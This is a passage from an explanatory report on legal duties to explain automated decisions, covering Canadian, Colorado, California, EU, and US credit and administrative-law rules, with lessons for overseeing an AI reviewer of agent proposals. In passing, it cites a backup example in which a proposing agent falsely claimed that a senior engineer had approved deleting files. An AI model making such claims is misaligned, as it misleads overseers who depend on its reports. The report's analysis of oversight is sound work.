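- the training data and the client's own data, with their sources;
- the criteria and operations that the system applied;
- its output, with whatever the client needs to interpret it;
- a justification of the decision, including the principal factors behind it.

This list is the fullest, and it requires the department to describe how the system worked and justify the result. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision, so an explanation may have to include both the system's criteria and the official's own reasons.

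The sliding scale makes sense for AI reviewers, because deleting a customer database calls for more explanation than editing a draft document. But Canada assigns one level to a whole system. A system with mostly minor effects can still do serious harm in a single case, and the only explanation available to the person affected may then be a web page. An organisation with an AI reviewer could instead set the level for each proposal, according to how hard the proposed action would be to undo.

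### Colorado and the company that cannot explain

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it regulates technology that processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law applies when the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

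A company that uses such a system must say so in advance, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome it must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's part in it. The person can then request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data. Materially worse terms also count as an adverse outcome if they are likely to limit the person's access to the service, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A tenant who gets the flat but has to pay a much larger deposit may therefore be entitled to an explanation, even though the application was formally approved.

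The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft in August, would require a company to give the principal reasons for its decision specifically and accurately. The statutory list does not include reasons. Citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough, but citing "internal standards or policies" would not. If a reason rested on an inference, the company would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that the employer had inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and location, and a tenant would be told that they had scored 82 out of 100 for likelihood of damaging the property.

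Under the same draft, a company would not comply if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. Like the CJEU, the drafters did not accept complexity as an excuse. Companies could withhold trade secrets if they told the person they were doing so, but the draft had no rule for cases where the principal reason is a trade secret.

The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), found that the August draft went well beyond the statute. The department revised the draft in October and adopted the rules on 19 November. Some details changed, so the August wording shows what the department thought a good explanation contains but is not a reliable guide to what companies must now send.

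Businesses objected to some of the required contents. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies with many suppliers cannot trace every source of data by name, and proposed that they disclose categories such as public records. That would be much easier for companies, but a tenant whose file contains somebody else's eviction needs to know which database needs correcting. Crenshaw also argued that disclosing final scores could help outsiders reconstruct a scoring model. This is a risk if one person can submit many applications and compare the scores, but a single score reveals little.

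### Evidence that a person really decided

The adopted Colorado rules also cover companies that say a person made the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the relevant parts. If a system ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the company looks at the output before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The company can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the company decided against the output also helps. A company could probably rebut the presumption if its hiring manager interviewed every candidate and read their work samples, but not if the manager simply hired the top name on the list.

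The October draft had applied the presumption whenever the decision agreed with the output, and Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation. The objection is sound, because a careful manager will often agree with an accurate tool. But outsiders cannot observe what influenced the manager, and the company can more easily collect the evidence. The rules rely on signs of independent work rather than the manager's word. Overseers could look for the same signs in an AI reviewer by checking which files it opened before approving and how often it refuses.

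A person with an adverse outcome can also request meaningful human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine summarise the definition in the Act. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the task;
- not simply defer to the system's output;
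- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of input and the principal factors behind it.

The company does not have to disclose source code or model weights for this. It has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when a company may decline a request. The rules also forbid AI to assist in the review, so an AI reviewer cannot serve as the human reviewer. Apart from the requirement to be human, though, the definition describes a good AI reviewer. It would read the list of files itself instead of the agent's summary, and would not treat the agent's proposal as the default.

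Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives people no new right to sue. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. Enforcement was on hold in early December 2026 because the AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the court's order also covers the Act that replaced it. The Act excludes certain uses of automation for cybersecurity, fraud prevention and system reliability, which are among the most likely jobs for an AI reviewer.

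### What California requires about the logic

California's privacy statute directs the state's privacy agency to make businesses disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, a phrase it shares with the GDPR. The agency's rules turn the phrase into a list. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes them in *A view from DC*, people can learn:

- the specific purpose of the system;
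- how it processed their information to generate the output, including the parameters and the output itself;
- the outcome, and how the business used the output;
- how the business will use the output in future decisions.

Before using the system, the business must also disclose which categories of personal information affect the output and what happens if the person opts out.

California's list focuses on the system's calculation and does not expressly require the main reasons for the result. A landlord might disclose that the system considered income, rent and payment history, and that it gave the applicant 61 points when the minimum was 70. The applicant might still have to guess which factor kept the score down. The rules apply whether a service is provided or denied, so a successful applicant can ask for the same information.

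These rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's. Small businesses are largely exempt, and the rules apply only when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If the person meets this test, the business owes no explanation under these rules, even if the decision usually follows the system's score.

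### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has the shortest list. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses job applicants or eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, as Article 15 of the GDPR does for solely automated decisions.

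The Act does not define the main elements. An employer might state that the candidate lacked a qualification, that the interview went badly and that a ranking tool had put the candidate fortieth. Whether the employer must also explain why the tool ranked the candidate there depends on how broadly courts read the system's "role". After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU may read the term broadly, but the wording does not require it to.

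It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July postponed those duties, to December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. The postponement concerns the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face the right already applies. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so an employer could argue that no system qualifies yet. That chapter also contains suppliers' duty to give their customers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Until that duty applies, even a willing employer may not know enough to explain the system properly.

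### Which items recur

The table compares what each text entitles the affected person to learn. "Draft" marks items from Colorado's August draft rules.

| Item | France | Canada | Colorado | California | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's role in the decision | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data, or categories of data | yes | yes | on request | yes | no |
| Sources of the data | yes | yes | on request | no | no |
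| Criteria applied and how the system processed the data | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Score or other output | no | yes | draft | yes | no |
| Main reasons for the decision | no | yes | draft | no | "main elements" |
| Weight of each criterion | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Training data | no | yes | no | no | no |
| System's name, version and developer | no | no | on request | no | no |
| Future use of the output | no | no | no | yes | no |

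The system's role in the decision is the only item on every list. That information is useful to someone who doesn't know whether a person or a machine turned them down, but an AI reviewer's overseers already know what made the decision.

The weights are the most demanding item. The parents can catch a false explanation by checking whether the city's stated points add up to the stated total. A language model that approves a proposal on general impressions has no such sum to disclose. It can always write out its main reasons, but the reader cannot test them in a similar way.

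Sources and versions are easier for an AI reviewer to supply, and the organisation can check both against its own logs. In the backup example, the statement that a senior engineer had agreed came from the agent that proposed deleting the files. A rationale that named the source of each fact would have made this obvious. The version number would let an overseer repeat the review on the same model.

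## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders in the United States from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants the right to know why they were refused. Legislators hoped that lenders who had to name a reason would find it harder to act on a forbidden one. They also wanted applicants to learn how lenders judged them and correct mistakes, such as a bankruptcy that belonged to someone with a similar name.

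The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules in *12 CFR Part 1002*, known as Regulation B. The regulation applies to creditors in general, and section 1002.9 sets out their duty to give reasons. An official commentary interprets the regulation paragraph by paragraph, and a lender that follows it in good faith is protected from liability.

### Who receives a notice

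A creditor must give reasons after an adverse action. Adverse actions include refusing credit, offering worse terms and closing a customer's account, unless the creditor is closing nearly all accounts of the same type. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a points formula or a neural network made the decision. Adding a person to the process therefore does not remove the duty, whereas genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

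The creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. It can communicate an approval by providing the card or the money. If it refuses, it must either send the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. It then has 30 days to reply to a request. Businesses with revenues above a million dollars have weaker rights and usually have to ask for the reasons.

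A person who applies for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000 has not suffered an adverse action, but if they turn the offer down, the lender owes them reasons for refusing the original request. An informal enquiry can also trigger the duty. If a customer asks about mortgages and the bank checks their record and says it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy, the bank has refused credit.

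### Which reasons count

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal reasons for the decision. A lender may not simply refer to its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary, also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

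This rule requires a faithful explanation, and it is much older than the CJEU's requirement. If a scoring system considers the age of the applicant's car, and this was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. Low income would be a more plausible reason, but citing it would break the rule if income had played no part.

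Lenders often combine a score with a person's judgment, and the commentary requires the reasons to come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and the officer's review decides the outcome, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a fixed rule excludes everyone with a certain mark on their record, the lender must disclose that mark. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.

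A language model that reads applications and decides on them does not fit this scheme well. Regulation B treats every method of assessing creditworthiness as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound scoring system, so a language model's unscored verdict would probably count as a judgment. But the commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental decision to be based on the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", and here there is no such person. The general rule about factors actually considered still applies. A log could show which documents the model received, but a bank statement in the input did not necessarily affect the verdict.

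The commentary also allows lenders to give applicants less information in two ways. First, Regulation B sets no limit on the number of reasons, but the commentary describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders generally treat four as the maximum. Second, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people would guess correctly in that case. They would have more trouble with a machine-learning model in which a factor can count against someone at both ends of its range, so that "income" might mean that the income was too low for the loan or suspiciously high for the stated job.

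### The key factors behind a credit score

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses information from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It may list a fifth if the number of recent enquiries about the applicant is a key factor.

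The companies that calculate scores usually supply these factors as reason codes. A reason code is a short number that stands for a stock phrase, such as one about balances being too high relative to credit limits. The lender prints the phrases in its letter.

The key factors behind an applicant's credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision. Suppose an applicant has a respectable score, slightly reduced by high card balances, and the lender refuses because the applicant has been in their job for only two months. The key factor is the card balances, but the principal reason is the length of employment. An applicant who read only the key factor might pay off the cards, apply again and receive the same refusal. Under the commentary, a lender therefore cannot substitute the key factors for the principal reasons, or simply state that it consulted a credit report.

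An American lender that relies on a bought score still has to give the reasons for its own refusal, which avoids the gap that OQ faced in Germany. In practice, this arrangement depends on the scoring company's codes being right.

### One refusal, two top reasons

A points system produces a total, so the lender has to work out which factors led to a refusal. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

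Take a lender that scores four factors and requires 90 points. The applicant has 75.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 45 | 15 |
| Debt use | 20 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| Length of history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Recent applications | 15 | 12 | −3 | 14 | −1 |
| Total | 75 | 92 | 17 | 105 | 30 |

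The applicant's main weakness is a short credit history when compared with people who only just passed, but payment history when compared with everyone. The lender may lawfully give either reason, but the applicant can do different things about each. Someone whose history is too short can usually only wait, whereas someone with a poor payment history can look for payments that the credit bureau wrongly recorded as late.

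If the lender lists every shortfall, the two notices contain the same three reasons, and Regulation B does not require a particular order. The choice of method matters when the lender gives only one or two reasons, or when a system has many more than four factors, because the method then determines which factors the applicant never hears about.

The lender added up the points, and a point lost for a short history counted exactly as much as a point lost for late payments. A factor ranks first only by comparison with some group, so neither ranking describes the calculation itself. The rankings can still be compared by how much the applicant would have gained from improving the factor each one puts first. If the applicant's length of history had matched that of people who just passed, the total would have been 85, and the lender would still have refused. If payment history had matched the average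 of all applicants, the total would have been exactly 90. With other numbers, length of history could have helped more, and neither method is designed to find a change that would have been enough for approval.

The commentary also accepts any other method with results substantially similar to either of these. This standard is loose because the two methods can identify different top reasons. The lender does not have to disclose which method it used.

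### Models without a points table

Lenders increasingly use machine learning to predict who will repay. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies technology in finance, lists more accurate predictions among the benefits, with fewer mistaken refusals and fewer loans to people who cannot repay them. The gain comes partly from letting the effect of one factor depend on others. A late payment may matter little for someone with a 20-year credit record and a great deal for someone with a one-year record. Such a model has no fixed number of points for a late payment, so the lender cannot fill in a table like the one above.

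The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. SHAP, the software from the phone contract example, calculates it for models, with the factors as the players. One starts with a reference applicant, whose score serves as the baseline, replaces that applicant's data with the real applicant's one factor at a time, and notes how much the score moves at each step. Because the size of a step may depend on the order, one averages over all possible orders. In symbols, the value for factor *i* among *n* factors is

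φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values.

Suppose a model gives 100 points to an applicant with a long credit history and no late payments, 90 to one with a long history and late payments, 85 to one with a short history and no late payments, and 45 to one with both problems. The pass mark is 80, and our applicant scores 45.

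Changing the payments first lowers the score by 10 points, and the short history then lowers it by another 45. In the opposite order, the short history lowers it by 15 points and the late payments by 40. The averages are 25 points for late payments and 30 for the short history, which add up to the full difference of 55. Length of history is the top reason because its average is larger.

As in the phone contract example, a different baseline gives a different answer. If the reference applicant also has a short history but has paid on time, the whole difference of 85 − 45 = 40 is attributed to late payments.

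Either notice would also omit that the applicant would have passed with only one of the two problems. Regulation B does not require the lender to mention this. A counterfactual explanation would have shown that fixing either problem was enough.

The commentary's two methods are special cases of the Shapley calculation. In a points system, each factor adds its points regardless of the others, so the order makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the gap between the applicant's points and the reference group's average for that factor. The table above therefore contains two sets of Shapley values with different baselines. Lenders could choose a baseline long before machine learning, and the regulator accepted this. With machine learning, a factor's contribution also depends on the other factors, which makes the ranking harder to check by eye.

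The calculation above lets each factor vary independently, which can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. Lenders can instead fill in the missing data with values that usually go with the applicant's other characteristics. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) showed that this method can assign a contribution to a factor the model never uses. If a model uses the age of someone's oldest account but not the person's own age, the method may still attribute part of the refusal to the person's age, because the two usually go together. A lender that reported this would break the commentary's rule that reasons may relate only to factors actually scored, and would seem to be admitting to age discrimination.

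The reasons a lender gives also depend on how it groups variables. For example, a model might have eight variables about late payments, covering different periods and types of loan, each accounting for 3 points of an applicant's shortfall. Income accounts for 6, debt for 5, recent applications for 5 and time in the current job for 4. A list of the top four variables would omit late payments, although together they account for 24 of the 44 points. If the lender adds up the eight variables first, late payments become the largest reason by a wide margin. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, which is a good argument for grouping, but the lender still decides how to group the variables.

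*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared widely used explanation methods on several datasets, including one about credit, and found that they often disagreed, for example about which factors were most important. The data scientists interviewed for the paper mostly settled such conflicts with rules of thumb. In an earlier project, FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven technology companies on lending models, and no tool did best in every test. Some did identify factors that were connected to the refusals, so a lender can reasonably use one if it first checks the tool against its own model.

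Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions, as the two baselines do. Their disagreement still makes "the principal reasons" a less definite phrase than the law assumes. A regulator could reduce the problem by prescribing a baseline. Comparing people with applicants who just passed seems the better default, since a rejected applicant presumably wants to know what separated them from the people who got the loan. A prescribed baseline would stop lenders from choosing whichever one gives convenient reasons, but it would not make the reasons more complete.

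### Whether complexity excuses a lender

In 2020 the CFPB encouraged lenders to experiment with AI and stressed how flexible the notice rules were. Two years later it took a stricter position, stating in Circular 2022-03 that a creditor cannot excuse a missing or vague explanation on the grounds that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. A footnote added that explanation software only approximates the model, so the creditor must be able to verify that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for the most opaque models. On that view, a lender that cannot verify its reasons has to use a different model.

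Circular 2023-03 concerned the sample notices attached to Regulation B, which include a checklist with entries such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". Under the text in force in August 2026, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, proper use of the forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. The CFPB rejected some lenders' reading that this only required them to tick the nearest box. It said that if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would not be accurate. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

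The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the bureau did not consider the withdrawal necessarily final and was still reviewing which documents to keep. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular.

The withdrawal removed no legal duties, because a circular only tells enforcement agencies how the CFPB reads the law. The statute still requires specific reasons, Regulation B requires the principal ones, and the commentary requires them to be accurate. None of these contains an exception for complicated models. Under the instructions for the sample forms, ticking the closest entry is not enough if the lender relied on something else. A federal appeals court had reached much the same conclusion in *Fischl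 v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car loan case in which the lender had taken the phrase "credit references are insufficient" from a sample checklist.

Lenders lost clarity, particularly about the requirement to verify explanation software, which appeared only in the 2022 footnote. A lender could now argue that any recognised method is good enough. The better reading of the commentary is still that the reasons must be accurate, whatever software produced them, but a court would have to reach that conclusion for itself.

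In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to parts of Regulation B other than the duty to give reasons, mainly its treatment of disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good justification. The final rule of April 2026 left the duty to give reasons in place. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August that the notice rules already require specific and accurate reasons and that regulators should enforce them.

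Better Markets also argued that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking data that stand in for a protected characteristic, and that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect this. If so, notices cannot replace that analysis. An applicant can learn from an accurate notice that "length of residence" counted against them, but it takes the records of thousands of applicants to show that this factor mostly excludes people of one race.

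Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a similar concern in November 2026, warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant's rights after a refusal based on such records also depend on where the lender got the data. If the rent history came from a company that sells consumer reports, the lender must identify that company, and the applicant can dispute the record with it. If the lender worked out the rent from the applicant's own bank statements, the applicant may receive only the Regulation B notice.

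### How bank supervisors approach AI refusals

Applicants seldom see enough to tell whether a reason is accurate, so they rely heavily on supervisors, who can inspect the model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning scores, but not a language model that reads loan applications.

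On 4 November, the OCC addressed part of that gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. It covers AI in general despite its title, which uses the terminology of a recent executive order. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely, even though it does not bind them as a rule would.

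Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework that covers credit decisions, among other uses. The framework lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a system's risk, along with reversibility, autonomy and the effect on customers. It also states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

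Better Markets found the framework inadequate, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group objected that it does not address the risk that a model rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The week before, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

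Better Markets itself said in August that the guarantee already exists on paper. The request for audits is stronger. Examiners can tell from a bank's notices whether the reasons are specific. To check whether they are accurate, examiners have to take a sample of refusals, rerun the model with the factors cited as reasons changed, and see whether the score changes. The framework would be more useful if it included instructions for this test. The OCC could reply that the framework covers AI in every part of a bank's business, and that examiners have separate procedures for Regulation B. The OCC is also not the main enforcer at the biggest banks, because the CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2025, however, the CFPB planned to cut its examinations by half.

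Applicants can also sue. A lender that breaks the rules owes compensation for the harm it caused and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A bad notice does not entitle the applicant to the loan. These remedies do little when a notice is specific and sounds reasonable but is wrong, because the applicant has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### What applicants learn from a notice

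Lenders have sent these notices for about fifty years, but there is little published research on how many recipients read, understand or act on them. The evidence on related questions is mixed.

Some credit reports contain errors that applicants can get corrected. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, about 1,000 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. Roughly one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and for about one in twenty participants the correction was large enough to move them into a better risk category. Such people would know where to look if a refusal notice named the right factor. But the participants had help, and the study did not test whether a refusal letter would have led them to the mistake.

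Some people also change their behaviour when they learn how lenders see them. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, 2021) found that borrowers who received messages telling them they could look up their credit score made fewer late payments, had higher scores afterwards, and were less likely to overestimate their scores. This is encouraging for the educational purpose of the notices, although these borrowers could look up their scores repeatedly, while a refused applicant gets a single letter. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, however, argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosures mostly fail because people do not read them or cannot use them, and that regulators respond by adding more.

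*Data Access and AI Explainability* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses explanations together with people's access to their own data, and the credit rules suggest why the two belong together. A notice that gives "delinquent credit obligations" as a reason is of limited use until the applicant can see which debt the lender meant. The free credit report supplies that detail, so the notice can stay short. Applicants have no equivalent report for data that never passed through a credit bureau.

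The preference for no more than four reasons is defensible on this evidence. A list of 30 factors would be more complete, but hardly anyone would read it, and a lender could hide the factor that mattered among the others. The commentary's permission to leave out how a factor counted is harder to defend, because "too many recent applications" is barely longer than "recent applications" and tells the applicant what to change. Applying for fewer loans to improve a score is also roughly what the lender wants, which should ease any worry that such detail helps people game the score.

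A lender that sends an applicant only four reasons could still keep the full list of contributions, the comparison group and the model version for examiners. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to assess it and the notice for 25 months. It does not expressly mention the model or the comparison group, and nobody can recalculate the contributions without them.

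An organisation with an AI reviewer could store this kind of material from the start. Unlike a lay reader with a single letter, its overseers can search thousands of rationales by machine, so a limit of four reasons would serve no purpose. They also need to know which way each factor counted. If a rationale gave only "age of files" as the reason for approving a deletion, it would meet the commentary's standard for describing a factor, but the overseers could not tell whether the reviewer thinks old files or new ones are safe to delete.

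## How United States courts test an agency's reasons

A federal agency's reasons get closer scrutiny than a lender's short rejection letter, which hardly anyone compares with the calculation behind it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a person harmed by an agency's decision can ask a federal court to set it aside as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Act does not define these words, and judges have worked out case by case what an agency must explain for its decision to stand.

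The Act covers rules, orders, licences and refusals, but courts cannot review every decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the decision must be final, and the challenger must have suffered a concrete injury. Courts usually cannot review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action. If a case meets these requirements, the judges ask whether the decision was reasonable and whether the agency explained it adequately. They may not replace the agency's judgment with their own.

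### Only the grounds the agency gave

Federal Water Service Corporation controlled water, gas and electricity companies in thirteen states. It needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. Between 1937 and 1940, while the Commission considered one plan after another, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the final plan, these shares would have become stock with a book value about three and a half times what the managers had paid. The Commission approved the plan on condition that the managers gave up the shares for the purchase price plus 4 per cent interest.

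The Commission accepted that the managers had acted openly and paid a fair price. It imposed the condition because courts had long forbidden trustees to trade in property they looked after, and it thought the same principle bound company managers. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a majority of the Supreme Court found no such rule in the earlier cases. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and an expert regulator could sensibly stop them from trading while it is under way.

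The Court agreed that the Commission had broad powers to deal with such abuses. But the Commission had not relied on its expertise when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground. The majority wrote that an agency's action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

Appeal courts uphold a lower court's judgment that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending it back would only waste time. The Court treated the Commission differently because Congress had given the Commission the choice of policy. If the judges had upheld the order on a policy that the Commission never adopted, they would have made that choice themselves.

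Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, thought that the Commission's reasons were already clear and that the majority was merely asking for "more words". Later events partly support his view. The Commission reconsidered the case, rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947. However, in its second explanation the Commission defended the policy as its own, which it had not done in the first.

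### An approval without any reasons

Tennessee wanted to use federal money to build a six-lane interstate highway through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis. The highway would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the park's zoo off from the rest. Federal statutes barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. Even without one, the plan had to do everything possible to limit the harm. One Secretary agreed to the route in 1968, and another, John Volpe, gave final approval in 1969. Neither Secretary explained in his announcement why the road could not go around the park.

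Residents and conservation groups sued. The government responded with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that the Secretary had made the decision personally and that it was supportable. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits, but the Supreme Court rejected them as post hoc rationalisations in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). No statute required the Secretary to publish formal findings, so their absence did not by itself invalidate the approval. The APA requires courts to review the "whole record", however, so the trial judge had to look at the material that was before the Secretary at the time of the decision.

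For a highway, this administrative record might include route maps, engineering studies, cost estimates and letters from the city. The judge decides whether the Secretary, with this material, could reasonably have believed that every other route was impossible or posed unusual problems, and does not hold a new trial about where the road should go. The agency compiles the record, and courts normally presume that it is complete. The record tends to leave out internal drafts and advice, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) are not part of it.

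A record can show what information an official had without showing why the official made the decision. A map of a northern route, for example, proves that the department knew about the route, but not why it rejected it. The Court therefore allowed the trial judge to call the officials who took part in the decision as witnesses, or to accept new written findings from the Secretary. The judge had to read such findings critically, because they would also be partly post hoc. The ban on later reasons is less strict when an agency gave none at the time, since a court may have no other way to learn why the agency acted.

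Black thought the whole matter should go back to the Secretary because nothing in the record suggested that anyone had tried to obey the statutes. Tennessee never built the highway through the park.

### How short an explanation can be

In 1967 a group applied to the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller refused in a brief letter. When the applicants asked for reconsideration, he replied in a second letter that he could not reach "a favorable conclusion as to the need factor". He listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area, which totaled about $40 million.

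An appeals court found the Comptroller's explanation for refusing a bank application too unclear to review and ordered a trial at which the applicants could prove their case afresh. The Supreme Court overturned that order in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). The explanation was "curt", the justices wrote, but it gave the decisive reason, that the town did not need another bank. If the judges wanted to know more, they could ask the Comptroller for affidavits or testimony, but they could not let the Comptroller defend the refusal on some other ground. If the record did not support the finding about need, they had to cancel the refusal and return the application to the Comptroller.

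An explanation can therefore be very short, provided that it commits the agency to a reason that others can test against the record. A rationale stating that some backup files are past their retention limit and that no program uses them is about as detailed as the Comptroller's second letter, and an overseer could check it just as easily. Both texts offer little beyond the bare facts. The Comptroller's list showed that Hartsville had banks, but it included no comparison with other towns to show whether it had enough.

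One sentence of explanation would rarely be enough for a decision that affects the whole country, because far more people have a stake in it and the agency has more objections to answer.

### Ignoring part of the problem

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required car makers to protect people in the front seats with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which are attached to the door and close around the passenger without the passenger doing anything. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. It estimated that the two devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

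By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts for good. NHTSA concluded that the requirement might cost a billion dollars and achieve little, so it withdrew the requirement. The insurer State Farm, among others, went to court. In the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), the justices held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule is normally arbitrary and capricious if:

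- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
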